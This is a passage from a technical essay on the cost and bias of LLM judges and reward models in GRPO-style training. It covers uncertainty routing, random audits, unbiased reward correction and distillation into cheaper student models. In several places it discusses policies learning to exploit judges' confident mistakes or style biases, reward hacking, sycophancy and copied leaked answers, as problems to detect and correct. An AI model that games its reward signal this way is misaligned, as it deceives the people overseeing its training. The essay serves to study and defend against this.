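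Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. Almost all of this gain came from the harder questions, on mathematics, code and logic, where the share rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat it was 95.3% with or without reasoning. Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to length. When another model padded out the wrong answer, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without.

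These gains suggest that reasoning helps most when the judge can work out which answer is right. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern when they told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 73% to 37% on one set of human preferences, but only from 92% to 82% on mathematics questions.

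Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favour the later answer, but DeepSeek-R1 did so less than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model they paired it with. Averaged over four preference datasets, R1 was 11 points more accurate when the better answer came second, while V3 was about 35 points more accurate. But reasoning made judges newly vulnerable to phrases that imitate reasoning, which could sway the verdict even when they added nothing to the answer.

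Style bias is harder to remove. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges for 12 biases. They found that reasoning judges were less susceptible than others, but were still biased by length, position and attractive formatting. Soumik found that written reasoning was the best single remedy for three judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points, probably because it turns every disagreement into a tie.

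More reasoning doesn't always reduce a judge's bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) studied pointwise judges, which assess one answer at a time, choosing its score from a list of descriptions. The judges favoured scores at particular places in the list. In a test with GPT-OSS, a statistic for this bias fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, but was 58 at high effort. Values above about 9.5 are statistically significant. Changing the order of the list changed which answer scored highest for 15–41% of prompts, which would also change the advantages in GRPO. For the judges that benefited from averaging over random orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

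Reasoning can even make a pointwise judge worse. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation before the score, which made the judges' probabilities less informative about slight preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without, using the average score in both cases. Small models did need the explanation when choosing between two answers directly. None of the models tested were trained to reason at length, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from reasoning models. But a developer with an ordinary pointwise judge should test it without explanations before spending compute on them.

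### Shortening the reasoning

Several recent judges reason only when a quick verdict seems uncertain. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the judge first names the better answer with a single token. If the model rates one answer at least about 150 times as probable as the other, the program accepts the verdict. Otherwise the judge writes a reflection and decides again. To keep the reflection from repeating the first verdict, the team trained the judge on every pair twice, forcing a different first verdict each time.

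*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test but also checks whether the judge assigns noticeable probability to tokens other than the two verdicts. The judge reasons only if both signs indicate doubt. The table gives average accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

| Judge | Quick verdict only | Reasoning when unsure | Always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 14 billion | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% |
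| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 76.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion | 77.6% | 84.3% | 84.2% |

The first judge loses 1.8 points compared with always reasoning. Another version by Zhu and colleagues, trained with different reinforcement learning, reached 79.2% with quick verdicts alone, so training may recover some of the accuracy without any reasoning.

The 8-billion-parameter judge loses nothing on average, but it saves only 22.5% of the tokens. In the worked example, that would cut the operations of a pairwise call by 6% and its price by 15%. The token saving was 39% on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most are hard. Rollouts from one policy tend to be close in quality, so the token saving in training may be closer to 6%.

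*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by generating several short answers at once. If at least 80% agree, as happened in about 58% of benchmark cases, the program accepts the majority answer. This check should need little extra compute because the short answers share a cached prompt. It also works when a provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities.

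It is less clear how these shortcuts affect a policy in training, because the accuracy figures come from fixed pairs. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter judge skipped reasoning in 5,687 of 14,632 cases and was wrong in only 214 of them. But when it skips reasoning, it works like a non-reasoning judge, the type that policies exploited at every size in the Meta and Yale study. A policy could learn to write answers that the judge confidently gets wrong without reasoning about them. A developer could check whether such errors become more common during the run by sending a random share of confident cases through the full reasoning.

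## Judging only some of the rollouts

Another way to save compute is to score every rollout with a cheap model and call the expensive judge for only some of them. The cost is then

cost per rollout = cost of the cheap score + share judged × cost of full judging

In the worked example, the judge-to-policy ratio is 0.375 for a scalar reward model and 6.1 for judging all pairs in both orders. Using the reward model on every group and also fully judging a tenth of them brings the total ratio to about 1.0.

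When the judge uses less compute, running the scalar model on every rollout can cancel the saving from judging only some of them. A pointwise call with reasoning has a ratio of 0.625. If the scalar model scores every rollout and this judge also scores half of them, the total is 0.69, more than the 0.625 for judging them all. The combination saves operations only if the judge scores fewer than 40% of the rollouts. The limit for saving money is higher, at 77%, because the scalar model generates no text.

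### Ways to choose what to judge

With random sampling, every rollout has the same chance of going to the judge, so the judged cases are representative of the rest. Routing by uncertainty instead picks the cases where the cheap model seems least reliable. (The cheap model can come from human preference data or from training on the judge's own verdicts.)

A developer can also drop whole prompts. Dynamic sampling, a common method for tasks with automatic checks, discards groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which groups go to a compute-intensive grader. The policy makes 16 attempts at each software repair task, and tests show which attempts work. For groups with both passes and failures, the grader inspects the code, runs its own checks and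 ranks the passing solutions. The program then moves some of the advantage from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. If three of four rollouts pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.25 before grading. With quality weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages become +0.31, +0.25 and +0.19, so the total stays the same.

This takes one grading session per group. With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, a session took about 2,000 seconds on average. Dong and colleagues cut this to about 600 seconds by training their own grader, and they overlapped grading with generation for other tasks. They could also skip groups where only one rollout passes, since there is nothing to rank, but then the grader wouldn't check those groups for solutions copied from leaked answers.

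The remaining option is to judge only some of the rollouts in a group, which can make the rewards worse. Suppose the correct scores for four rollouts are 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, and the low-compute model adds 0.25 to each because they all use bullet points. The advantages are still correct because the shared bonus cancels out. If the judge then corrects only the third rollout's score, that rollout's advantage falls from 0 to −0.90, the same as the worst rollout's, because the program compares the corrected score with three scores that are too high.

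### A reward model that measures its own uncertainty

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid mixing scores in this way by routing pairs of answers. The model that uses less compute is a pairwise reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,766 human preferences. It reads two answers together and estimates the difference in reward between them, without generating text. The judge that uses more compute is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before choosing the first answer, the second or a tie.

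They chose a pairwise model because uncertainty is hard to define for a scalar one. Only the differences between a scalar model's scores matter, so two scalar models can agree on every comparison yet give very different scores, and the gap between their scores would look like uncertainty.

To measure uncertainty, the program converts the model's internal state at the last token into 4,096 numerical features. After training, it passes over the training pairs once more and records which combinations of features occur in them. A new pair gets an uncertainty close to 1 if its features resemble those of the training pairs, and higher if they don't. The program also divides the estimated reward difference by this uncertainty, which shrinks the estimate for unfamiliar pairs. These additions lowered accuracy by less than one point on two benchmarks.

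This uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a pair is, so it can be low for two familiar answers of nearly equal quality. Xu and colleagues intended this, because a stronger judge can't settle which answer is better when people disagree, but it may do better on material that the weaker model has never seen.

If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaces the lower-compute model's estimate. A win counts as a reward difference of +2, a tie as 0 and a loss as −2. A rollout's advantage is its average reward difference from the others in its group. For example, if the lower-compute model puts rollout A ahead of B, C and D by 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, A's advantage is 0.87. If the judge then compares A with B and prefers B, the 0.4 becomes −2, so A's advantage falls by 0.8 to 0.07 and B's rises by 0.8.

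The fast model scores each pair in both orders, and the program averages the results. The second pass adds little time because the model generates no text. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, appears to have seen each pair in only one order. The training run had 116,736 pairs (six for each of 19,456 prompts), and the paper counts 21,363 judge calls as 18.3%, which matches one call per judged pair. Any position bias in DeepSeek-R1 would therefore remain in its verdicts, though only as noise if the order of the answers is unrelated to their quality or style.

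The second order matters more when measured in operations. With the text lengths of the worked example and about 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1, the lighter model's three passes per rollout have a ratio of 1.9. Calling the judge for 18.3% of pairs adds 1.1, for a total of 3.0. Judging every pair once without the lighter model would have a ratio of 6.1, so routing avoids 82% of the calls but saves only about half of the operations.

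### Accuracy and time on a benchmark

RM-Bench has 11,943 pairs of answers that differ in both correctness and style. In its hard part, the correct answer is written more plainly than the wrong one, so a model that rewards length or formatting tends to choose the wrong one. Xu and colleagues compared sending pairs to the judge based on uncertainty with sending the same number at random.

| Pairs judged | Hard part, by uncertainty | Hard part, random | All parts, by uncertainty | All parts, random | Seconds, by uncertainty | Seconds, random |
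|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 44.9% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 | 518 |
| 2.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 | 625 |
| 10.7% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| 26.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| 44.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| All | 78.9% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 | 5,642 |

Routing by uncertainty was more accurate than random routing for the same number of calls, except on the hard part with the fewest calls. It also took longer, because the uncertain pairs were harder and the judge presumably reasoned longer about them. With 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, the uncertain pairs took 19% longer than the same number of random ones, excluding the faster model's 518 seconds. In the same 3,007 seconds, random routing could judge more pairs and would reach about 78.5% accuracy, by interpolation. That reduces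 uncertainty routing's advantage from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

The difference in time was larger on RewardBench. Judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds in total, compared with 361 for a random 24.1% and 1,113 for all of them. Judging only the uncertain pairs therefore cut the number of calls to the judge by about three quarters, but the total time by only about half. These times also depend on the service that ran DeepSeek-R1, which accepted at most 200 requests per minute, so they are a rough guide to the difference in compute.

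### Results in training

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four rollouts per prompt. The table shows the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, where another judge compares its answers with GPT-4's.

| Pairs judged | Chosen by | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | – | 28.1% | 25.4% |
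| 6.6% | Uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.0% | Uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 18.3% | Uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 6.4% | Random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 9.3% | Random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 17.5% | Random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing in every comparison here, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, so those for 28.1% and 29.8% overlap. Two of the three random runs scored below the run without any judge calls. Replacing some low-compute estimates with better verdicts shouldn't make a policy worse, which suggests that chance variation between runs is about as large as the effects in the table.

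No run had DeepSeek-R1 judge every pair, so it is unclear whether judging 18.3% of them achieved most of the possible gain or only a small part. Judging every pair would have taken just under ten hours at 200 calls per minute.

A threshold of 1.30 sent 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in training. The policy's rollouts were evidently much more like the data the smaller model was trained on. A fixed threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed budget, because the share of pairs sent to the judge can drift as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during the run to stay within a limit on judge calls. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which routes between reasoning and non-reasoning judges under a budget, describes such shifts in the data as a largely overlooked problem for routers.

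### Confident mistakes

The reward model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. Suppose the annotators usually preferred the longer answer in the training pairs. A new pair with one long and one short answer then resembles the training data, so the model favours the long answer with low uncertainty and the router doesn't call the judge. The policy can therefore learn to write longer answers without triggering any extra judge calls.

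The RM-Bench results support this objection. The router used 44.1% of the calls needed to judge every pair, and the last column below shows what share of the gain from judging every pair it achieved.

| Part of RM-Bench | No judge calls | 44.1% judged, by uncertainty | All judged | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the correct answer) | 87.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 77% |
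| Hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 44.9% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 60% |

Routing by uncertainty still beats random routing on the hard part, where random routing achieved only 42% of the gain. But the router misses more of the available corrections when style misleads the cheap model. With 10.7% of all pairs judged, which is within the range used in training, it achieved 13% of the gain on the hard part, compared with 9% for random routing. So at a realistic budget, routing by uncertainty leaves most of this bias in the rewards.

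Random audits can find errors that the cheap model is confident about, because they do not depend on its uncertainty. If a pointwise judge checks a random 1% of the rollouts in each step, with 2,048 rollouts per step as in Nemotron 3 Nano, it completes about 1,000 audits in 50 steps. If the gap between the judge's score and the cheap score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the audits estimate the average gap with a standard error of about 0.006. The developer can also compare audited answers with and without bullet points. With 500 of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, so a bonus of 0.05 for bullet points would be easy to detect. In the worked example, these audits add less than 0.01 to the judge-to-policy ratio.

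Small random samples can miss rare errors. If a trick appears in one rollout in a thousand, 1,000 audits have a 37% chance of missing it. Reinforcement learning makes a successful trick more common, so later audits will probably find it, but by then the policy will have learned it.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) therefore proposes a method for choosing which outputs to check, called envelope sampling. It assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's, and picks outputs to limit how badly the trained policy could do under that assumption. The developer can draw these outputs by rejection sampling or by fine-tuning a model on a modified reward. Experts label them, and the developer recalibrates the judge before training the policy. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), envelope sampling reduced reward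 hacking, while recalibrating on ordinary outputs of the starting model did not. A developer could replace the experts with a judge that uses more compute.

Throughout training, Xiaomi regularly audits agents' attempts offline for reward hacking and uses the findings to close loopholes in the tasks, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its models of that name. The grader described by Dong and colleagues also sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the program computes the group's advantages. The share of confirmed hacks, which excludes any the grader missed, stayed below 2% throughout training.

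### Correcting the average reward

A developer can also use the randomly selected verdicts to correct the rewards themselves. Suppose the program sends each rollout to the judge with probability p. The reward is

reward = cheap score + (gap / p if judged, otherwise 0)

where the gap is the judge's score minus the cheap score. Since a rollout goes to the judge with probability p, the average correction is p × gap / p, which equals the gap. The average reward is therefore the judge's score, however biased the cheap model is. The judge's own biases remain.

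For example, if the low-compute score is 0.6, the judge's score is 0.4 and p is 0.1, the reward is 0.6 in 90% of cases and 0.6 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.4 in the other 10%. The average is 0.4, which matches the judge's score, but no single reward is close to it.

The correction has an average of gap and an average square of gap²/p, so its variance is gap²/p − gap². Averaged over rollouts, this gives

added variance = (1 − p)/p × mean squared gap

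With p = 0.1 and a mean squared gap of 0.04, the added variance is 0.36, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewards 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25 used earlier have a standard deviation of 0.18. Judging half of the rollouts lowers the added variance to 0.04.

Making the low-compute score more accurate also reduces the noise. If audits show that long answers score too high by a predictable amount, the program can subtract that amount first, so the correction only has to cover the remaining error.

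The probability of being judged can differ between rollouts, as long as the program sets it above zero before the judge gives a verdict. The program can therefore combine routing with audits. For example, it could send the judge all of the most uncertain 18% of rollouts and a random 10% of the others, dividing the gap by 0.1 for those audited at random. The judge would then see about 26% of the rollouts. Routing alone can't be corrected this way, because the less uncertain rollouts have no chance of being judged.

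Simply replacing the lightweight scorer's score with the judge's score on a small share of rollouts leaves most of the bias in place. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) allows this replacement on a randomly chosen share of rollouts. If that share is 10%, the average reward still contains 90% of the lightweight scorer's bias. The method's lightweight scorer adjusts for length, which should reduce the remaining bias.

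### Use in language model training

The correction comes from survey statistics, where researchers combine a rough estimate for everyone with exact measurements for a few. A recent version is prediction-powered inference. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says this method had been used with language models almost entirely for evaluation, and applies it to several kinds of training, including GRPO.

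In the GRPO experiment, a policy with 3 billion parameters learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems. A noisy reward model scored all the rollouts, in groups of eight. For 5%, 10% or 30% of the prompts, the program also checked every answer against the known solution. It computed advantages separately for the two kinds of reward and used the checked groups to correct the policy update.

Frankel and colleagues show that the noise in an unbiased update has a lower limit, which depends on the number of checked prompts. Adding more cheap scores can't reduce it further, except in the special case where the cheap scores predict the checked updates perfectly. Their own method therefore applies only part of the correction:

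share of the correction applied = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias in the update computed from the low-compute scores, n is the number of checked prompts in the batch, and S is the variance per checked prompt that those scores can't explain. If B² equals S/n, the program applies half of the correction, which leaves half of the bias. It applies more of the correction when n or B is larger.

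The partly corrected method solved 72.1% of new problems with 5% of prompts checked and 75.2% with 30%. The unbiased method scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. Using only the checked prompts, or mixing both kinds of reward without a correction, did even worse.

This is evidence that the correction can work in GRPO, but the trusted reward was a known answer, not a debiased judge. The formula balances bias and noise within a single step, but over a whole run patterned errors do more damage than noise, so accepting some style bias may be riskier than the formula suggests. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the remaining bias shrinks towards zero during training.

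*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An AI judge labels many pairs, and people label a few. Because the two sets of answers can come from different models, the method gives more weight to human-labelled answers that are typical of the AI-labelled set. A developer who reuses verdicts from earlier in a run would need similar weights because the policy has changed since then, but fresh audits don't need them.

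### Why a rollout's value depends on its group

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, study how to save compute in group-relative training by leaving some rollouts unfinished. Their starting point is that the policy update is an average over pairs of rollouts. For rollouts i and j, the pair contributes

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where r is the reward and s is the change in the policy's weights that would make the rollout more likely. If two rollouts have the same reward, their pair contributes nothing. A rollout therefore has no fixed value of its own.

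Choosing rollouts by their individual uncertainty can miss the most useful pairs, which are those whose rewards are likely to differ. If one rollout has a 90% chance of succeeding and another has a 10% chance, each is fairly predictable, but their rewards will differ 82% of the time. Two rollouts that each have a 50% chance are individually more uncertain, but their rewards will differ only half the time.

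PAIR generates the first 256 tokens of each of 16 rollouts and predicts each one's chance of success and final length. It uses these predictions to set the probability of finishing each rollout. A pair enters the update only if both of its rollouts are finished. To keep the average correct, PAIR divides each pair's contribution by the probability of finishing both.

The same problem arises if a developer has no scores that take little compute to produce and leaves unjudged rollouts out of the update. Suppose the judge scores each rollout with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Both rollouts in a pair then have scores only 1% of the time, and the program must multiply the contribution of each such pair by 100. If the judge instead scores whole groups, each with a probability of 10%, the program makes the same number of judge calls on average, but 10% of pairs have both scores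 and the multiplier is 10.

If a low-compute model scores every rollout, the correction from the previous section doesn't need these pair probabilities, because every rollout has a reward and can enter the update. But judging whole groups can still reduce the noise. If the model scores all eight rollouts in a group 0.2 too high, the mean squared gap is 0.04, and judging a random 10% of individual rollouts adds a variance of 0.36 to each reward. If the program instead judges the whole group or none of it, all eight rewards receive the same correction, which disappears when the program subtracts the group mean. However, the same number of judge calls then covers fewer prompts.

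These results apply to a simple form of the update. Nomand and colleagues point out that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, biases the average update again, and so does clipping. The correction suits Dr. GRPO better because it skips this division.

PAIR's experiments are less convincing than its mathematics. It reports higher accuracy than full GRPO with about half the generated tokens, but its error measurements conflict. Among the methods that finish only some rollouts, leaving out the pair correction gives the smallest error in one test and the largest in another. The method also reduces generation rather than judging, so it doesn't show how much judging a developer could save by taking the rest of the group into account when choosing rollouts.

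## Training a cheap reward model on an expensive judge's verdicts

Routing keeps the debiased judge running throughout training, even if it scores only some of the rollouts. Distillation uses the judge only before training. The judge labels a fixed set of answers, a student model that needs less compute learns to reproduce the labels, and the student then scores every rollout.

### The procedure

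The developer collects prompts and has the policy answer each one at least twice. The answers should resemble those the reward model will later score, so *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early paper on replacing human labels with a model's, generated its pairs with the same model it then trained with reinforcement learning.

The full debiased judge compares every pair of responses in both orders, using every panel member and as much reasoning as the developer wants. A program combines the verdicts into one label per pair, and the reward model is trained on these labels. The developer then tests the reward model on pairs it has not seen and freezes its weights. The frozen model can then score rollouts in any run on similar prompts without further judge calls.

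### Turning several verdicts into one label

When a label simply names the winner, the usual training loss for a scalar student is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the student's scores for the winner and the loser, and σ is the logistic function. A soft label p, the judges' average support for answer 1, enters as a weighted sum of the two possible outcomes:

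loss = −p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

This loss is smallest when r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose three judges compare a pair in both orders and five of the six verdicts favour answer 1. Then p is 0.83, and the student should score answer 1 higher by 1.6. If the verdicts split three to three, the student should score the answers equally. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead in score grows, even if the winner had only a narrow majority of the verdicts.

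In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on soft labels from a PaLM 2 model. The PaLM 2 model first wrote an explanation of which of two summaries was better. The researchers then took its probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. They repeated this with the summaries swapped and trained the reward model on the average of the two results. People liked the resulting policy's summaries as much as those of a policy trained on human labels.

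Averaging probabilities still understates the difference in quality. In the earlier example with a position offset of 1.5, the student learns a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.5. But a scalar student gives an answer the same score every time, so if all the gaps in a group shrink by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage.

*Constitutional AI* also found soft labels much better than hard ones. When the labeller reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked best, which kept the student's target reward gap between two answers to about 0.4 in log-odds at most.

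The soft-label loss is linear in p, so one verdict from a randomly chosen judge in a random order gives the same loss on average as all six verdicts. *Constitutional AI* similarly drew one of its 16 written principles at random for each of 182,831 comparisons, instead of asking the labeller 16 times, and the student behaved more robustly than with a single principle throughout. A developer could therefore use 120,000 calls to label 120,000 different pairs. But the student must also train on each additional pair, which in the worked example takes more computation than one judge call.

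### The break-even

Labelling 20,000 pairs in two orders with three judges takes 120,000 calls. Using the same panel to judge a million rollouts directly, comparing all pairs in both orders, takes 21 million calls, 175 times as many. At $0.0003 per call, the labels cost $36 and direct judging costs $6,300.

Counting only judge calls overstates the saving, because the developer also has to train the student, test it and run it on every rollout. The table assumes a scalar student with 8 billion parameters, two passes over the training pairs, and a test set of 2,000 further pairs with full labels.

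| Work | Ratio to the policy's computation over a million rollouts | GPU-hours at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 40,000 answers | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Labelling 20,000 pairs | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Training the student | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| Labelling 2,000 test pairs | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Scoring a million rollouts with the student | 0.38 | 6.7 |
| **Total with distillation** | **0.59** | **10.6** |
| Judging directly | 18.4 | 330 |

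Distillation needs about 31 times fewer operations, not 175 times fewer. The student's scoring accounts for nearly two thirds of the remaining operations, so using a smaller student would save more than using fewer labels. After about 12,000 rollouts, or six steps of 2,048 rollouts each, distillation has saved as many operations as it used before the run.

Accuracy on test pairs may not be enough to approve a student. Lee and colleagues trained one student on labels from a plain prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning. The first agreed with people on 77.9% of test pairs and the second on 74.2%, but the second produced the better policy. Running a trial of 100,000 rollouts and then checking the policy's answers with the full judge is a more direct test. It would add about 0.14 to the ratio, more than the training labels add.

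### Relabelling as the policy changes

A frozen student becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the student's training data. *Constitutional AI* reports that policies trained for too long against its student became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. One remedy is to have the judge periodically label a new set of the policy's current answers and update the student on them.

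If we count only judge calls, 175 rounds of 20,000 pairs would cancel the saving. If we count operations, including those for training the student and judging new test pairs, each round adds 0.21 to the ratio, and 87 rounds would cancel the saving. In a run of a million rollouts, 87 rounds would mean a new round every five or six steps. Relabelling every 50 steps would take about ten rounds and bring the ratio to 2.4, less than a seventh of the ratio for direct judging.

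These figures assume that each round trains the student only on the new pairs. If the developer instead retrains the student on all the pairs collected so far, so that it doesn't forget the earlier ones, each round takes more training than the last. The total then reaches 6.5 after ten rounds, and after 18 rounds almost none of the saving is left.

The saving also depends on how much compute the original judge uses. A judge that makes a single pointwise call with reasoning has a ratio of 0.63, compared with 0.38 for the student. Two rounds of labelling and training use up that difference, so distilling such a judge into a scalar model of the same size makes little sense unless generation time or the price per token is the main concern.

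Lee and colleagues also tried scoring summaries directly during training, so there was no student model to become outdated. The smallest PaLM 2 model rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The table shows how often people preferred each policy's summaries to those from the model before reinforcement learning.

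| Reward | Labeller or judge | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | Large PaLM 2 | 71% | 59% |
| Distilled student | Smallest PaLM 2 | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring | Smallest PaLM 2 | 74% | 65% |

People preferred the direct-scoring policy over the one trained on the same small model's distilled labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation loses information and the student becomes outdated.

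Another possible reason is that the small model labelled pairs for the student but rated single summaries when scoring directly. In pairs, it chose the same position in both orders 56% of the time, so many of the averaged labels probably contained little information. Direct scoring avoided that problem. It also needed hardly more computation than a scalar model of the same size, because the program read the rating from the probabilities of a single token. The result is a good reason to try a direct pointwise score before distilling a weak pairwise judge, but it is weaker evidence about distilling a strong one.

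### Choosing a student

The student can be a scalar model, a linear probe, a generative model or a program. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal state. A generative student writes a verdict, as the original judge does, and a program scores answers with ordinary code. The table compares them in the worked example. The probe checks 7.5 rubric criteria of 50 tokens each, and the server reuses the cached prompt and answer for all of them.

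| Student | Parameters | Judge-to-policy ratio | Seconds per rollout on an otherwise idle GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Scalar model | 1.7 billion | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Linear probe | 1.7 billion | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Pointwise judge, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1.7 billion | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Program | – | Close to 0 | Runs on a CPU |

Without caching, the probe must process the whole answer again for every criterion, and its ratio rises to about 0.6. The small reasoning judge needs a third as many operations as the larger scalar model but takes about fifty times as long per rollout when it runs alone.

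### A probe trained on 500 answers

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on science questions. Each question has a rubric of about seven or eight criteria, such as using the right formula. The reward is the weighted share of criteria an answer meets.

The student model is Qwen3-1.7B with frozen weights. It reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and a linear classifier turns its internal state at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the training labels. For the reinforcement learning experiment, it labelled 500 answers on a total of 3,766 criteria for about $2.43.

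On a fixed test set, the probe agreed with GPT-4o far better than the small model's written verdicts did. The macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.835 for the probe and 0.443 for the written verdicts. This probe had more training labels, from 1,000 questions, but 100 questions were enough to reach 0.805. The small model evidently contained information about the criteria that it did not use when writing its verdicts.

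Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored the trained policies' answers to 100 new questions.

| Judge in training | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
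| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 8-billion-parameter generative judge used 24.98 hours of judge time, 10.7 times as much as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, which used 2.33 hours. The whole run took 11 hours 12 minutes with the generative judge and 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe. That is only 21% less, because many judge calls ran at the same time and the policy still had to generate answers and train on them.

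The higher score for the probe's policy is weaker evidence, because the two confidence intervals overlap and GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores. The generative judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the evaluation favours the probe wherever GPT-4o's judgments don't match the quality of the answers. The generative judge was also a modest baseline, since it gave a verdict on each criterion without reasoning.

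Some of the improvement over the original policy is real. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy 72 times and the original 6 times. The probe-trained policy also answered 38.8% of the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, up from 33.5% for the original. But neither test included the policy trained with the generative judge, so the results don't show which judge was better.

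Xie and colleagues did not train a policy directly on GPT-4o's scores either, so it is unclear how much was lost in distillation. By the step they used for the comparison, the policy had generated 25,600 rollouts. At the same price per label as the training data, scoring them all with GPT-4o would have cost about $124.

The 8-billion-parameter probe had the highest agreement with GPT-4o but produced the worst of the trained policies. In a sample of eight groups from late in training, it gave every answer a reward above 0.95, with a within-group standard deviation of 0.0005. Xie and colleagues suggest that this left GRPO too little variation to learn from. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also magnify any noise in these rewards. A developer can spot this problem during a run by monitoring the spread of rewards within groups.

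The probe may also need new labels when the answers change. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to the test set, the probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741. Half the answers in the larger set still came from the original sources, so the drop on the new answers was probably larger. On medical questions, a probe trained only on science reached 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. Relabelling 500 answers costs only $2.43, but the developer has to notice that it is needed.

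### Programs as judges

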